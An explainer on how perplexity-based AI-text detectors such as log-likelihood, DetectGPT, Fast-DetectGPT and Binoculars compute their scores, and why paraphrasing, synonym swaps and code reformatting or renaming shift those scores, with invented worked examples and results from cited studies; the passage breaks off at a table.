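# How paraphrasing and code refactoring change perplexity-based AI detection scores

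## What perplexity detectors measure and which edits they meet

A perplexity-based detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text or piece of code by using a second language model to measure how predictable each word or symbol is. It classifies highly predictable text as probably machine-written. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, list academic integrity checks, content moderation and hiring among the uses of AI-text detectors. They add that people usually run text through grammar correction and formatting before it reaches a detector.

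A programmer writes a short Java function by hand, runs a formatter that re-indents it and puts spaces around the operators, and then renames the variables `t`, `p` and `q` to `total`, `price` and `quantity`. The function has the same author and still computes the same thing, but its detector score changes. In Java, C# and C++, indentation, line breaks and extra spaces carry no meaning (except in C# and C++ preprocessor directives), as *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) points out. Variable names don't affect what the program does either, but *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) found that shuffling them within a method made the code harder for language models to predict.

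### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a run of spaces. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, handle spacing differently. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizer choice, describes some that reduce every tab, newline and run of spaces to a single space, some that keep each run as one or more tokens, and some that turn each space into a token. Re-indenting a file therefore changes the token sequence unless the tokenizer collapses spacing.

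At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and the surprisal grows as the probability shrinks. The table below shows this calculation, using natural logarithms, for the central line of the Java function before and after renaming. Each version is split into five tokens, and the probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

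| Position | Original token | Probability | Surprisal | Renamed token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t` | 0.02 | 3.91 | `total` | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | `=` | 0.80 | 0.22 | `=` | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 3 | `p` | 0.05 | 3.00 | `price` | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 4 | `*` | 0.50 | 0.69 | `*` | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 5 | `q` | 0.25 | 1.39 | `quantity` | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Sum | | | 9.21 | | | 5.74 |

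The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of its log-probabilities, so −9.21 for the original line and −5.74 for the renamed one. Because a sum grows with the length of the text, detectors usually take the mean, here −1.84 and −1.15. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *t*, given all tokens before *t*) )

where N is the number of tokens. The original line has a perplexity of about 6.3 and the renamed line about 3.2. A perplexity of 6.3 corresponds to an even choice among roughly six tokens at every step. Mean log-likelihood and perplexity hold the same information, and they rank texts in exactly opposite order.

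The example is simplified in two ways. A real model would also give `=` and `*` new probabilities after the renaming, because the tokens before them have changed, and a long name may take up several tokens. *Back to the Future* (2026), which uses surprisal to study code readability, divides it by the number of bytes rather than tokens so that names of different lengths can be compared. It keeps the preceding code fixed, substitutes different names for the same variable, and measures each name's surprisal under a small code model.

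### The assumption that machines write predictably

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a given model. It is evidence about authorship only on the assumption that models write more predictable text than people do. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) justified this assumption with an argument that later detectors inherited: most systems produce fluent text by choosing from the tokens to which they assign the highest probabilities, while people also use unlikely words. In their samples, words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions appeared 2.41 times as often in human texts as in generated texts.

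*C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese text, still relies on this assumption and describes the log-likelihood detector in nearly the same terms, cautiously saying that machine text "may therefore receive a higher likelihood." Data from small or older generators also support the assumption. In *A Metric-Driven Evaluation of Rephrased and Generated Texts*, Antipova and Horban took 500 scientific abstracts and had two small models write new ones from the titles alone. The human abstracts had a mean perplexity of 48 under GPT-2, against 25 and 17 for the generated ones. The test favoured the assumption because both models ran at temperature zero, where a model always outputs its most probable token. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) also found lower perplexity in answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B than in human answers to the same kinds of question.

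But people write predictable prose too. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the examples of second-language writers, who may use a narrower vocabulary, and technical fields with standard formulations. He describes a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and those flagged by all seven had significantly lower perplexity. That error rate applies to the 2023 detectors, not current ones, but predictable human writing remains a problem for any detector that relies on predictability alone.

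### Zero-shot and trained detectors

A zero-shot detector uses an existing language model to compute a statistic such as perplexity and compares it with a cut-off, without any training on labelled examples. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to texts whose authors are known to be human or machine. Both types also exist for code, and *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares six likelihood statistics with several classifiers built on code models. Some products combine the two approaches. Antipova and Horban describe GPTZero as a trained classifier that relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence.

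"Zero-shot" can also mean asking a chat model, in plain language and without examples, who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) show in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that this now works very well. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one as AI-written, and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Neither thresholds a perplexity score, so their low error rates do not transfer to detectors that do.

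### From a score to a verdict

The operator has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. Shill and Nandi scored half of their unedited human texts, set the threshold so that 1% of that half was flagged as machine-written, and measured everything on the other half. A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it flags, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts it flags. "TPR at 1% FPR" means the TPR at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts.

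The table converts three of their results into counts, assuming 1,000 texts of each kind and a threshold that hits its 1% target exactly. Log-likelihood is the plain statistic from the worked example. Binoculars is a zero-shot detector that compares two language models, and RADAR is a trained classifier.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, of 1,000 | Machine texts flagged, of 1,000 | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
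|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 10 | 210 | 1% | 21% | 0.752 |
| Binoculars | 10 | 740 | 1% | 74% | 0.854 |
| RADAR | 10 | 240 | 1% | 24% | 0.874 |

AUROC, in the last column, needs no threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one machine text and one human text in which the machine text has the more machine-like score. For log-likelihood this is about 75 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. RADAR has the highest AUROC of the three but catches only a third as many machine texts as Binoculars at the strict threshold, so someone who has to act on individual verdicts should look at the TPR and FPR first. These two rates describe only texts whose origin is already known. The share of flagged texts that are machine-written also depends on the proportion of machine texts among those checked.

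A threshold set on one collection of texts may not give the same false positive rate on another. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold for Binoculars on one benchmark, GEN, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. When they applied it unchanged to another benchmark, DetectRL-X, it flagged 30.2% of the unedited human texts.

### The scoring model and the generator

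The scoring model is the language model a detector uses to compute probabilities. The generator is the language model that wrote the text, if one did, and the detector usually runs without information about which model that was. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguished the case in which the detector uses the generator's own probabilities from the general case, in which it uses another model's. They expected the method to work in the general case too, as long as the generator was a large model that sampled in a similar way.

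Low perplexity often fails to distinguish the output of current generators from human text. Tang and colleagues scored unedited English texts with Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023. The AUROC of plain log-likelihood was 0.76 on the benchmark HART, 0.56 on DetectRL-X and 0.43 on GEN. A value below 0.5 means that human texts were on the whole more predictable than machine texts. Within GEN, the AUROC was 0.78 for texts from GPT-OSS-120B but 0.03 for texts from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, where the human text was more predictable in about 97 of 100 pairs of one human and one machine text. The result also depended on the scoring model, as the AUROC on the same GEN texts was 0.37 with GPT-Neo-2.7B and 0.54 with Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues report a similar failure on code files that recent models had written from a specification.

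The predictability assumption is therefore best treated as a claim about a particular generator, scoring model and kind of text. In the Java example, renaming lowered the line's perplexity, which makes the line look more machine-written only where machine code is more predictable than human code.

### A classification of edits

*Navigating the Shadows* (Zhou, He and Sun, 2024) groups twelve edits to prose by whether they act on characters, words, sentences or the whole document. For code, *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) separates changes to names from changes to statements. The two schemes can be combined fairly easily.

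| What the edit touches | In prose | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and spacing | Extra or missing spaces, lost punctuation, wrong capitals, invisible characters | Re-indenting, moving line breaks, adding spaces around operators |
| Single words or names | Synonyms, spelling corrections, an added adverb | Renaming variables or functions, switching from snake case to camel case |
| Sentences or control flow | Rewording a few sentences, or translating them into another language and back | Splitting a declaration, reordering independent statements, restructuring a loop, deleting a comment |
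| The whole text | Paraphrasing, translation, polishing by a language model | Rewriting a file while keeping its behaviour |

The rows are ordered by how much of the text an edit can affect, but this doesn't reliably predict how far the score will move. Shill and Nandi found that simple character edits harmed detector performance more than paraphrasing did. Edits from different rows can also occur together. A grammar checker changes commas and words in one pass, and a programmer who tidies up a file will often rename and restructure at the same time.

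Language models often make the edits that affect a whole text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that people's own stories tended to become more predictable when three commercial models revised them. Whether a revised story still counts as human depends on the definition. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including one set of documents in which the lightest edit changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. These definitions can classify the same lightly polished essay differently, so an error rate for edited text is hard to interpret without knowing which one the evaluator used.

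### Ordinary edits and evasion

A benign edit preserves a text's meaning or a program's behaviour and serves an ordinary purpose such as house style or readability. Evasion is rewriting meant to get machine text past a detector. Shill and Nandi cite one rewriting model, trained by reinforcement learning, that reduced the average true positive rate to 0.001 at a 1% false positive rate. They contrast this with "incidental paraphrasing", a single pass through a general paraphraser, which no longer hides machine text from most of the detectors they tested.

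Edits meant to evade detection overlap a good deal with changes that happen for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues designed their edits to cover both users who disguise machine text to cheat and transmission noise, such as missing spaces between words. A student might swap in synonyms to escape a detector, or because a teacher complained about repetition.

In the set-up of Xu and colleagues, the detector receives only the file, without commit history or any other record of how it was written. Schnell compares the situation with Turing's imitation game, where the interrogator can follow up a doubtful answer with another question. A detector has only the finished text, so a programmer's tidied function and a disguised machine function get the same score if they are the same string of characters.

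## How the main likelihood scores are computed

A text's perplexity depends on its subject as well as its author. For example, a recipe written by a cook can be more predictable than a language model's story about an unusual animal. Most detectors that go beyond plain perplexity try to correct for this by comparing the text with an estimate of how predictable such a text should be. They differ in how they get the estimate and how many times they run a language model to do so. This computation is usually measured in forward passes. In each pass, the model processes the whole text once and returns its probabilities for every position.

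### Log-likelihood, log-rank and their ratio

Mean log-likelihood, the plain statistic from the Java example, needs one pass:

mean log-likelihood = (1/N) × Σ log p(token *t*)

Here and below, p(token *t*) is the probability of the token at position *t* given all the tokens before it. Implementations usually leave out the first token because nothing comes before it, so a text of 26 tokens gives 25 values. Taking the mean adjusts for the length of the text but not for any other difference between texts.

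Log-rank uses the same pass but replaces each probability with a position in a list. The detector sorts the vocabulary from the most to the least probable token at each position and notes the rank *r* of the token that occurred, where 1 is the top:

mean log-rank = (1/N) × Σ log r(token *t*)

Machine text tends to have a lower log-rank than human text. In an open-ended context, the most probable token may have a probability of only 0.05, so its log-likelihood is low even though its rank is 1. Log-rank therefore removes part of the difference between open-ended and narrow contexts. The logarithm also limits the influence of rare words, since a token at rank 10,000 adds 9.2 to the sum rather than 10,000.

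Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, combined the two into the log-likelihood log-rank ratio, or LRR:

LRR = mean surprisal / mean log-rank

Both quantities come from the same pass, so computing the ratio doesn't require another one. The ratio tends to be larger for machine text. Su and colleagues suggest that machine text may stand out more clearly in its ranks than in its probabilities, which would shrink the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator. The ratio is undefined when every token is rank 1, because the denominator is then zero, and it becomes unstable when nearly every token is rank 1.

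### DetectGPT: comparing a text with altered copies

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) estimates how predictable a text should be from slightly reworded copies of it. The copies keep the subject and most of the words, so the subject's predictability affects the original and the copies alike. The hypothesis is that small rewrites of a model's own text usually lower its log-likelihood, while small rewrites of human text may raise or lower it.

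The procedure has four steps:

1. Blank out randomly chosen two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone.
2. Let T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, write replacements. Repeat this to get about 100 altered copies.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the original and of every copy with the scoring model.
4. Subtract the copies' mean from the original's value, and divide by the copies' standard deviation.

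DetectGPT score = (log p(text) − mean of log p(copy)) / standard deviation of log p(copy)

A high score points to machine text. The division in step 4 typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC in the original tests.

Mitchell and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of curvature. If a text sits near a local peak of the model's log-probability, small steps in any direction lower the log-probability, and the average drop is larger when the peak is sharper. For a smooth function, the average drop after small random steps is proportional to the negative of the summed second derivatives (the trace of the Hessian matrix). Texts are discrete, so the argument treats each rewrite as a small step in a space of meanings. It is more an interpretation of the score than a proof that it works.

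With 100 copies, the scoring model runs 101 times, on top of the work of producing the copies. Su and colleagues proposed a variant called NPR, which divides the copies' average log-rank by the original's. On two of their three datasets, NPR with about 10 copies matched the accuracy of DetectGPT with about 100. For code, *Between Lines of Code* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds on DetectGPT's comparison with altered copies but makes the copies by inserting spaces and line breaks.

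### Fast-DetectGPT: replacing the copies with an expectation

DetectGPT is slow because changing a word alters the context of every word after it, so the model has to process each altered copy from the start. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the original text as context and considering which other tokens could have come next at each position. A single pass through the model produces the probabilities of all these tokens.

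The method uses a sampling model, with probabilities *q*, to say how likely each alternative is, and a scoring model, with probabilities *p*, to say how surprising it would be. The expected surprisal at a position is the average over the whole vocabulary:

expected surprisal at *t* = − Σ q(*v*) × log p(*v*), summed over every token *v*

variance at *t* = Σ q(*v*) × (log p(*v*))² − (expected surprisal at *t*)²

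The detector adds up the expected surprisals, subtracts the sum of the actual surprisals, and divides by the square root of the summed variances:

Fast-DetectGPT score = (Σ expected surprisal − Σ actual surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

A positive score means the text is more predictable than a random choice among the alternatives. Bao and colleagues first estimated the mean and variance from 10,000 random draws. The exact sums above gave almost the same accuracy and ran about 10% faster. When the same model is used for both roles, the method takes one pass, and the expected surprisal is the entropy of the model's distribution. Two different models take two passes and must share a vocabulary. In a timing test on news articles from five generators, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about 4 minutes.

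In the 2023 experiments, human texts scored close to 0 and machine texts around 3. If a generator drew every token at random from exactly the distribution that the detector uses, actual and expected surprisal would be equal on average, and its text would also score about 0. Machine text scores well above 0 only if its generator favours probable tokens more strongly than that distribution does. Gehrmann and colleagues also assumed that generators favour probable tokens, which they called biased sampling. Bao and colleagues speculated that training chat models on instructions and human feedback has a similar effect.

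### Binoculars: dividing by the expectation

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) uses what it calls the capybara problem to explain the need for an expected value. Someone asks a chat model for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but a detector normally sees only the answer. Without the request, "capybara" and "astrophysics" appear together for no visible reason, so the perplexity is high and the text looks human. In contrast, anyone would continue the prompt "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6", so the continuation has a very low perplexity whoever writes it.

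Binoculars divides the actual average surprisal by the expected one. The numerator is the log-perplexity of the text, and Hans and colleagues call the denominator the log cross-perplexity of the two models:

Binoculars score = mean actual surprisal / mean expected surprisal

Binoculars computes expected surprisal with the same formula as Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT takes the difference between observed and expected surprisal and divides it by the standard deviation of the surprisal, while Binoculars divides observed surprisal by expected surprisal. A low Binoculars score suggests that the text is machine-generated.

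GPT-4's answer to the capybara request shows how the correction works. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, above the averages for both human and machine texts, so a perplexity threshold would have classified it as human. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so it was classified as machine-written. That score implies an expected surprisal of about 3.0 per token. The subject was hard to predict, but the wording was considerably more predictable than expected for that subject.

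Hans and colleagues call the two models the observer and the performer. They describe the numerator as coming from the observer, but in their released code it comes from the performer, as Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) point out in *NormDetect*. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars* (2024), a step-by-step reimplementation, swaps the two names but performs the same calculation. It is therefore safer to identify the models directly. Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, supplies *p*, which gives the surprisals in both the numerator and the denominator. The base model, Falcon-7B, supplies *q*, the weights in the denominator. A new pair of models needs the same roles, because exchanging them gives a different score.

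Binoculars takes two passes, one for each model, and both models must use the same tokenizer. Cui and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per document and a peak of about 26 GiB of GPU memory for their own detector, which runs the same two passes. Hans and colleagues also tried using one model in both roles, which worked nearly as well, but the pair did better on all three kinds of text they compared.

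Dividing by an expected value doesn't correct for text that the models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested were classified as machine-written. The actual next word in these passages is more probable than the context would suggest, even where the context allows few continuations, because the passages appeared many times in the training data.

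### One short text, several verdicts

Suppose a language model, asked for a story about otters, writes the three tokens `otters repair clocks`, and a cook writes `bake until crisp`. To keep the arithmetic short, both detector models divide all their probability among three tokens at each position, and each model uses the same invented values at every position. The columns follow the performer's ranking of the tokens.

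| Text | Model | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `otters repair clocks` | performer (*p*) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| `otters repair clocks` | observer (*q*) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| `bake until crisp` | performer (*p*) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| `bake until crisp` | observer (*q*) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In both texts, each of the first two tokens is the performer's most probable choice at its position, and the last token is its second most probable. The cook wrote "crisp" where "golden" was more probable.

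For the otter text, the actual surprisals are 0.92, 0.92 and 1.05, with a mean of 0.96. The expected surprisal at each position is 0.35 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 1.05 + 0.30 × 1.39, or about 1.10. The Binoculars-style ratio is 0.96 / 1.10 = 0.87. The mean log-rank is (0 + 0 + log 2) / 3 = 0.23. The same steps for the recipe give an actual mean surprisal of 0.78 and an expected surprisal of 0.75.

| Score | `otters repair clocks` | `bake until crisp` | Looks more machine-written |
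|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | −0.96 | −0.78 | the recipe |
| Mean log-rank | 0.23 | 0.23 | neither |
| LRR | 4.16 | 3.38 | the otter text |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.29 | −0.05 | the otter text |
| Binoculars-style ratio | 0.87 | 1.04 | the otter text |

By log-likelihood, the cook's text looks more suspicious, simply because recipes leave little choice of words. Log-rank can't separate the two. The ratio ranks them correctly because it measures each text against its own context. The cook's last word was less predictable than its context would suggest, while the model's text stayed close to the most probable options where many words were plausible. Three tokens are far too few to classify a text reliably.

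### Accuracy then and now

The original papers reported high accuracy, but those figures are now mostly of historical interest. Mitchell and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.95 on fake news generated by a 20-billion-parameter model. Bao and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.99 when the detector could use the generator itself as its scoring model. Binoculars, by Hans and colleagues, detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at an FPR of 0.01%. Plain perplexity also reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on the same data, so those texts were easy to detect, and Binoculars' advantage was at strict thresholds. On news, it caught 95% of machine texts at the same FPR, compared with 65% for perplexity. But in a separate test in March 2024, it missed 75 of 129 GPT-4 texts.

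Cui and colleagues more recently compared the scores on 600 machine-written documents from RAID, a public benchmark, using the Falcon-7B models. They set each score's threshold to flag 0.1% of a set of human texts. Most of the machine-written documents had been edited in some way, from swapped synonyms to invisible characters, so the results below cover both edited and unedited text.

| Score | Value for machine text | Passes per text | Machine texts flagged |
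|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | higher | 1 | 14.5% |
| Mean log-rank | lower | 1 | 13.0% |
| LRR | higher | 1 | 8.8% |
| DetectGPT | higher | about 100, plus making the copies | not tested |
| Fast-DetectGPT | higher | 1 or 2 | 60.3% |
| Binoculars | lower | 2 | 41.3% |

The two scores that use an expected surprisal caught several times as many machine texts as the three that do not. LRR did worse than plain log-likelihood, although it had done better on average in 2023. The gap between Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars is less clear than it looks. For the single-model detectors, Cui and colleagues used the better of the results on the original text and on a version with cleaned-up characters, and Binoculars rose to 50.5% on cleaned text. Fast-DetectGPT also wrongly flagged 21 of a separate set of 7,521 human texts, compared with 7 for Binoculars.

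### Choices left to the user

These formulas don't fully determine a score. Two people can run nominally the same detector on the same text and get different numbers if they use different scoring models, if they split the text differently, or if only one of them includes the prompt.

**Scoring model.** The generator itself is usually the best scoring model if the user knows which model it was and can get its probabilities. In the 2023 tests, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC on five open models was 0.989 with the generator as scoring model and 0.968 with a fixed substitute. Commercial services often return probabilities for only a few top tokens, or none. Log-likelihood requires only the probability of the token that occurred, but expected surprisal requires the whole distribution. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part of the distribution so that Fast-DetectGPT can use a proprietary model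 for scoring.

When the generator is unknown, the substitute model should at least be trained on the language and kind of text being checked. Stachura (2025) replaced the English models in Binoculars with models trained on Polish, recalibrated the thresholds, and won a track of a Polish detection competition. A newer or larger model is not necessarily better. Binoculars' result of 41.3% in the table above fell to 0.7% when Cui and colleagues used a pair of Gemma-4-12B models. A threshold applies only to the models it was set for, so the published 0.901 is valid only for the Falcon-7B pair.

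**Context window.** A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so longer texts have to be split. Separate chunks take the least compute, but the first tokens of each chunk have almost no context and look more surprising than they should. A sliding window overlaps the chunks and scores each token only once, with more text before it. In an example from Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2's perplexity on the same test text falls from 19.44 with separate 1,024-token chunks to 16.44 when the window moves 512 tokens at a time. Moving half a window at a time roughly doubles the number of passes. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) also use half-window steps for the perplexity scores in *Luminol-AIDetect*.

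Hans and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring only the first 512 tokens of each document. This is fast and keeps the scores comparable, but the result covers only the opening. A long report with a human introduction and machine-written chapters would pass as human-written. Whichever method the user picks, they have to use the same one to score the texts that set the threshold.

A short text gives a noisy average, and its tokens have little context. In the reimplementation of Binoculars, the first 100 characters of the capybara passage (25 usable tokens) scored 1.04, clearly on the human side, while the whole passage (135 usable tokens) scored 0.76. Fast-DetectGPT's score also grows with length. If machine text is more predictable than expected by the same amount per token, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the denominator grows only with its square root.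 A text four times as long therefore gets twice the score.

Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT became steadily more accurate as they lengthened the passages, and Hans and colleagues found the same for Binoculars. No minimum length is safe for all detectors. An operator can find a minimum for a particular detector by cutting known human and machine texts to several lengths and checking the error rates at each. An operator can also set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. When Cui and colleagues tried this with Binoculars on cleaned text, the share of machine texts caught fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, and the number of human texts wrongly flagged fell from 7 to 5. A strict minimum excludes most comments, short answers and small functions from checking.

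When the user knows the question, as a teacher knows an essay question or a company knows the specification for its programming exercise, the detector can read it as context and score only the answer. This removes part of the capybara problem, because topic words that come from the question no longer look surprising. But human answers to the question also become more predictable, so the user needs a threshold based on human answers scored in the same way. The prompt someone gave a chat model may also differ a lot from the official question, for instance if it asked for a particular style.

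For most texts the prompt is unknown, so the score has to be computed without it. In 2019, Gehrmann and colleagues named hidden starting text as a possible weakness of their tool, but in a first informal check they saw its influence on the following text fade fairly quickly. Those were small models continuing a passage, whereas a current chat model follows its instructions to the end of the answer. This is a good reason to prefer a score that uses an expected surprisal when the prompt is missing.

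## Why a small edit changes the score

All the scores described above come from sums with one term per token. Perplexity uses the sum of the surprisals, Binoculars divides one sum by another, and DetectGPT compares the sum for a text with the sums for its altered copies. The effect of an edit therefore depends on which terms change and how many terms there are.

### How an edit enters the average

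Take a text of N tokens with a total surprisal of S, so that its mean surprisal is *m* = S / N. After someone replaces a few words, the new mean is:

new mean = (S + R + C) / (N + k)

Here R is the change in surprisal at the replaced words. C is the total change at all later tokens, which are the same as before but now have a different context. The text has also gained k tokens, or lost some if k is negative. Tokens before the edit keep their surprisal because the model reads from left to right. Subtracting the old mean gives:

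change in mean = (R + C − k × *m*) / (N + k)

Adding k tokens to a text raises its mean surprisal per token, *m*, only if the new tokens add more than k × *m* of surprisal in total. An edit can therefore make the whole text less probable and still lower its perplexity.

C is the hardest term to predict, and it can be positive or negative. An odd synonym may make the next few words harder to predict, but if the writer repeats it a paragraph later, its surprisal is usually lower the second time. Similarly, most of the surprisal from a renamed variable falls on its first appearance. Even a change that doesn't affect meaning can matter. *TokDrift* (2025), a study of code models, added a space after each operator in Java programs, and the accuracy of one model, Llama-8B, on Java benchmarks fell from 43.15% to 34.88%. The study measured accuracy on programming tasks rather than surprisal, but it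 shows that spacing alone can change a model's predictions.

### A worked substitution

The following numbers are invented. A text has 100 tokens with a mean surprisal of 2.0 nats (the unit of surprisal under the natural logarithm), so its perplexity is 7.4. An editor replaces five common words, each a single token with a surprisal of 1 nat, with rare words that have a surprisal of 7 nats. The table ignores the edits' effect on the surprisal of later words. In the rows with split words, the tokenizer cuts each new word into three tokens, and the two extra tokens add only 0.2 nats each because the start of a word usually makes the rest easy to predict.

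| Edit | Total surprisal | Tokens | Mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| Five rare words (7 nats), one token each | 230 | 100 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| Five rare words (7 nats), split into three | 232 | 110 | 2.11 | 8.2 |
| Five less rare words (4 nats), one token each | 215 | 100 | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Five less rare words (4 nats), split into three | 217 | 110 | 1.97 | 7.2 |

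Splitting the rare words removes almost two thirds of the increase in mean surprisal, although total surprisal is slightly higher. With the less rare words, splitting makes the mean fall instead of rise. The edited text is then less probable than the original but has lower perplexity, so a detector that thresholds perplexity would score it as more machine-like.

Context effects add to this. If each of the five rare words also made the next ten tokens 0.1 nats more surprising, the total would rise by another 5 nats. The mean in the second row would be 2.35 and the perplexity 10.5.

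Correcting spelling reverses the change in the example. A misspelled word is often both surprising and split into several tokens, so correcting five of them could move a text from the third row back to the first. The text then looks more predictable, although the author has only fixed typing errors.

Only 5% of the tokens changed in the second row, but perplexity rose by 35%. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) describe this in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* as a general weakness of scores that average over tokens, because a few modified tokens with extreme values can offset the evidence from all the others. Surprisal can't go below zero, but it has no upper limit. A token with a probability of one in a million contributes 13.8 nats, as much as seven average tokens in the example. Log-rank does have an upper limit, because a token can't rank below last place in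 the vocabulary. With GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, one token can add at most about 10.8.

Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the effect of k, as long as the old and new words have the same length in bytes. If the example text has 450 bytes, the edit in the last row raises its surprisal per byte from 0.44 to 0.48 nats, although it lowered the surprisal per token. But the result still depends on the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tested this with models that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The model with the smallest vocabulary looks best per token, while one with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens looks best per byte on English web text, even though none of these models has learned to predict anything. The same edit is therefore likely to shift the score by a different amount if an operator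 switches to a scoring model with another tokenizer.

### Why predictable text has more to lose

Suppose an edit replaces a share *f* of a text's tokens, and the new tokens have an average surprisal of *c*. If the edit changes neither the later context nor the number of tokens, and picks the words to replace at random, then on average:

change in mean = *f* × (*c* − *m*)

The increase is larger when the original mean *m* is lower. For example, if a machine text has a mean of 2.0 nats and a human text has a mean of 2.6, an editor might replace 20% of the tokens in each with tokens that average 5 nats. The machine text's mean rises by 0.60 to 2.60, while the human text's rises by 0.48 to 3.08. The edited machine text is now as predictable as the unedited human text. The gap between the two edited texts is also 20% smaller than the original gap, matching the share of tokens replaced.

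Shill and Nandi found the same asymmetry when they replaced a median of 21% of the words with synonyms. With log-likelihood, machine texts moved towards the human side by 93% of the original gap between the two groups, and human texts moved in the same direction by 77% of it. The gap therefore shrank by 16%, while the formula gives 21%. With Binoculars, to which the formula doesn't apply, the gap shrank by 44%. Shill and Nandi give the same reason for the asymmetry, that machine text consists of high-probability words and so loses the most likelihood when less likely words replace them.

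The size of the increase depends on how predictable the text is, not on who wrote it. Where the human texts are more predictable, as in part of the GEN benchmark, the formula gives them the larger increase. A formulaic report or an essay with a narrow vocabulary also gets a larger increase. But the mean falls if the new words are less surprising than the text's average, because *c* is then smaller than *m*.

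DetectGPT uses this asymmetry to detect machine text. Suppose the words that T5, the model that fills in the gaps, produces are about as surprising as those in ordinary human writing, so that *c* is 2.6. Replacing 15% of the tokens then leaves the surprisal of the average human text unchanged but adds 15 × 0.6 = 9 nats to a machine text of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesised this pattern.

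The replacements have to be plausible for this to work, because random words would make almost any text less probable, whether a person or a model wrote it. When Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the detector performed poorly.

The method is fragile for the same reason that it works. As an example of a suitable alteration, Mitchell and colleagues mention asking a person to rewrite one sentence without changing its meaning, which is also what an ordinary editor does. An edited machine text has therefore already lost some of the probability that DetectGPT expects it to lose. The size of this loss depends on the editor's choice of words, as the same simple model shows:

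| Machine text of 100 tokens | Mean before the test | Surprisal added by DetectGPT's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.00 | 9.0 nats |
| 15% replaced with ordinary words (2.6 nats) | 2.09 | 7.7 nats |
| 15% replaced with rare words (5 nats) | 2.45 | 2.3 nats |

Ordinary replacements remove 15% of the signal, and rare ones remove three quarters of it. Mitchell and colleagues imitated human revision by using T5 to replace five-word spans in machine-written news articles. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 even when nearly a quarter of the text was new. But T5 is designed to fill gaps with likely words, so this test is closer to the second row of the table than to the third. An editor who chose unusual words could lower the AUROC more with fewer changes.

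### Why an expected value does not cancel a substitution

Binoculars corrects for unpredictable subjects by dividing the actual surprisal by the expected surprisal, but this mostly doesn't correct for substitutions. The actual surprisal at a position depends on the token that occurs there, while the expected surprisal depends only on the two models' predictions from the preceding tokens. A new word's surprisal therefore counts in full in the numerator, but the word affects the denominator only at later positions, where it is part of the context.

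In the worked example, we assume an expected surprisal of 2.5 nats per token, or 250 nats in total, and 0.3 nats for each of the ten extra positions created by the split words.

| Edit | Actual total | Expected total | Perplexity | Binoculars ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 250 | 7.4 | 0.80 |
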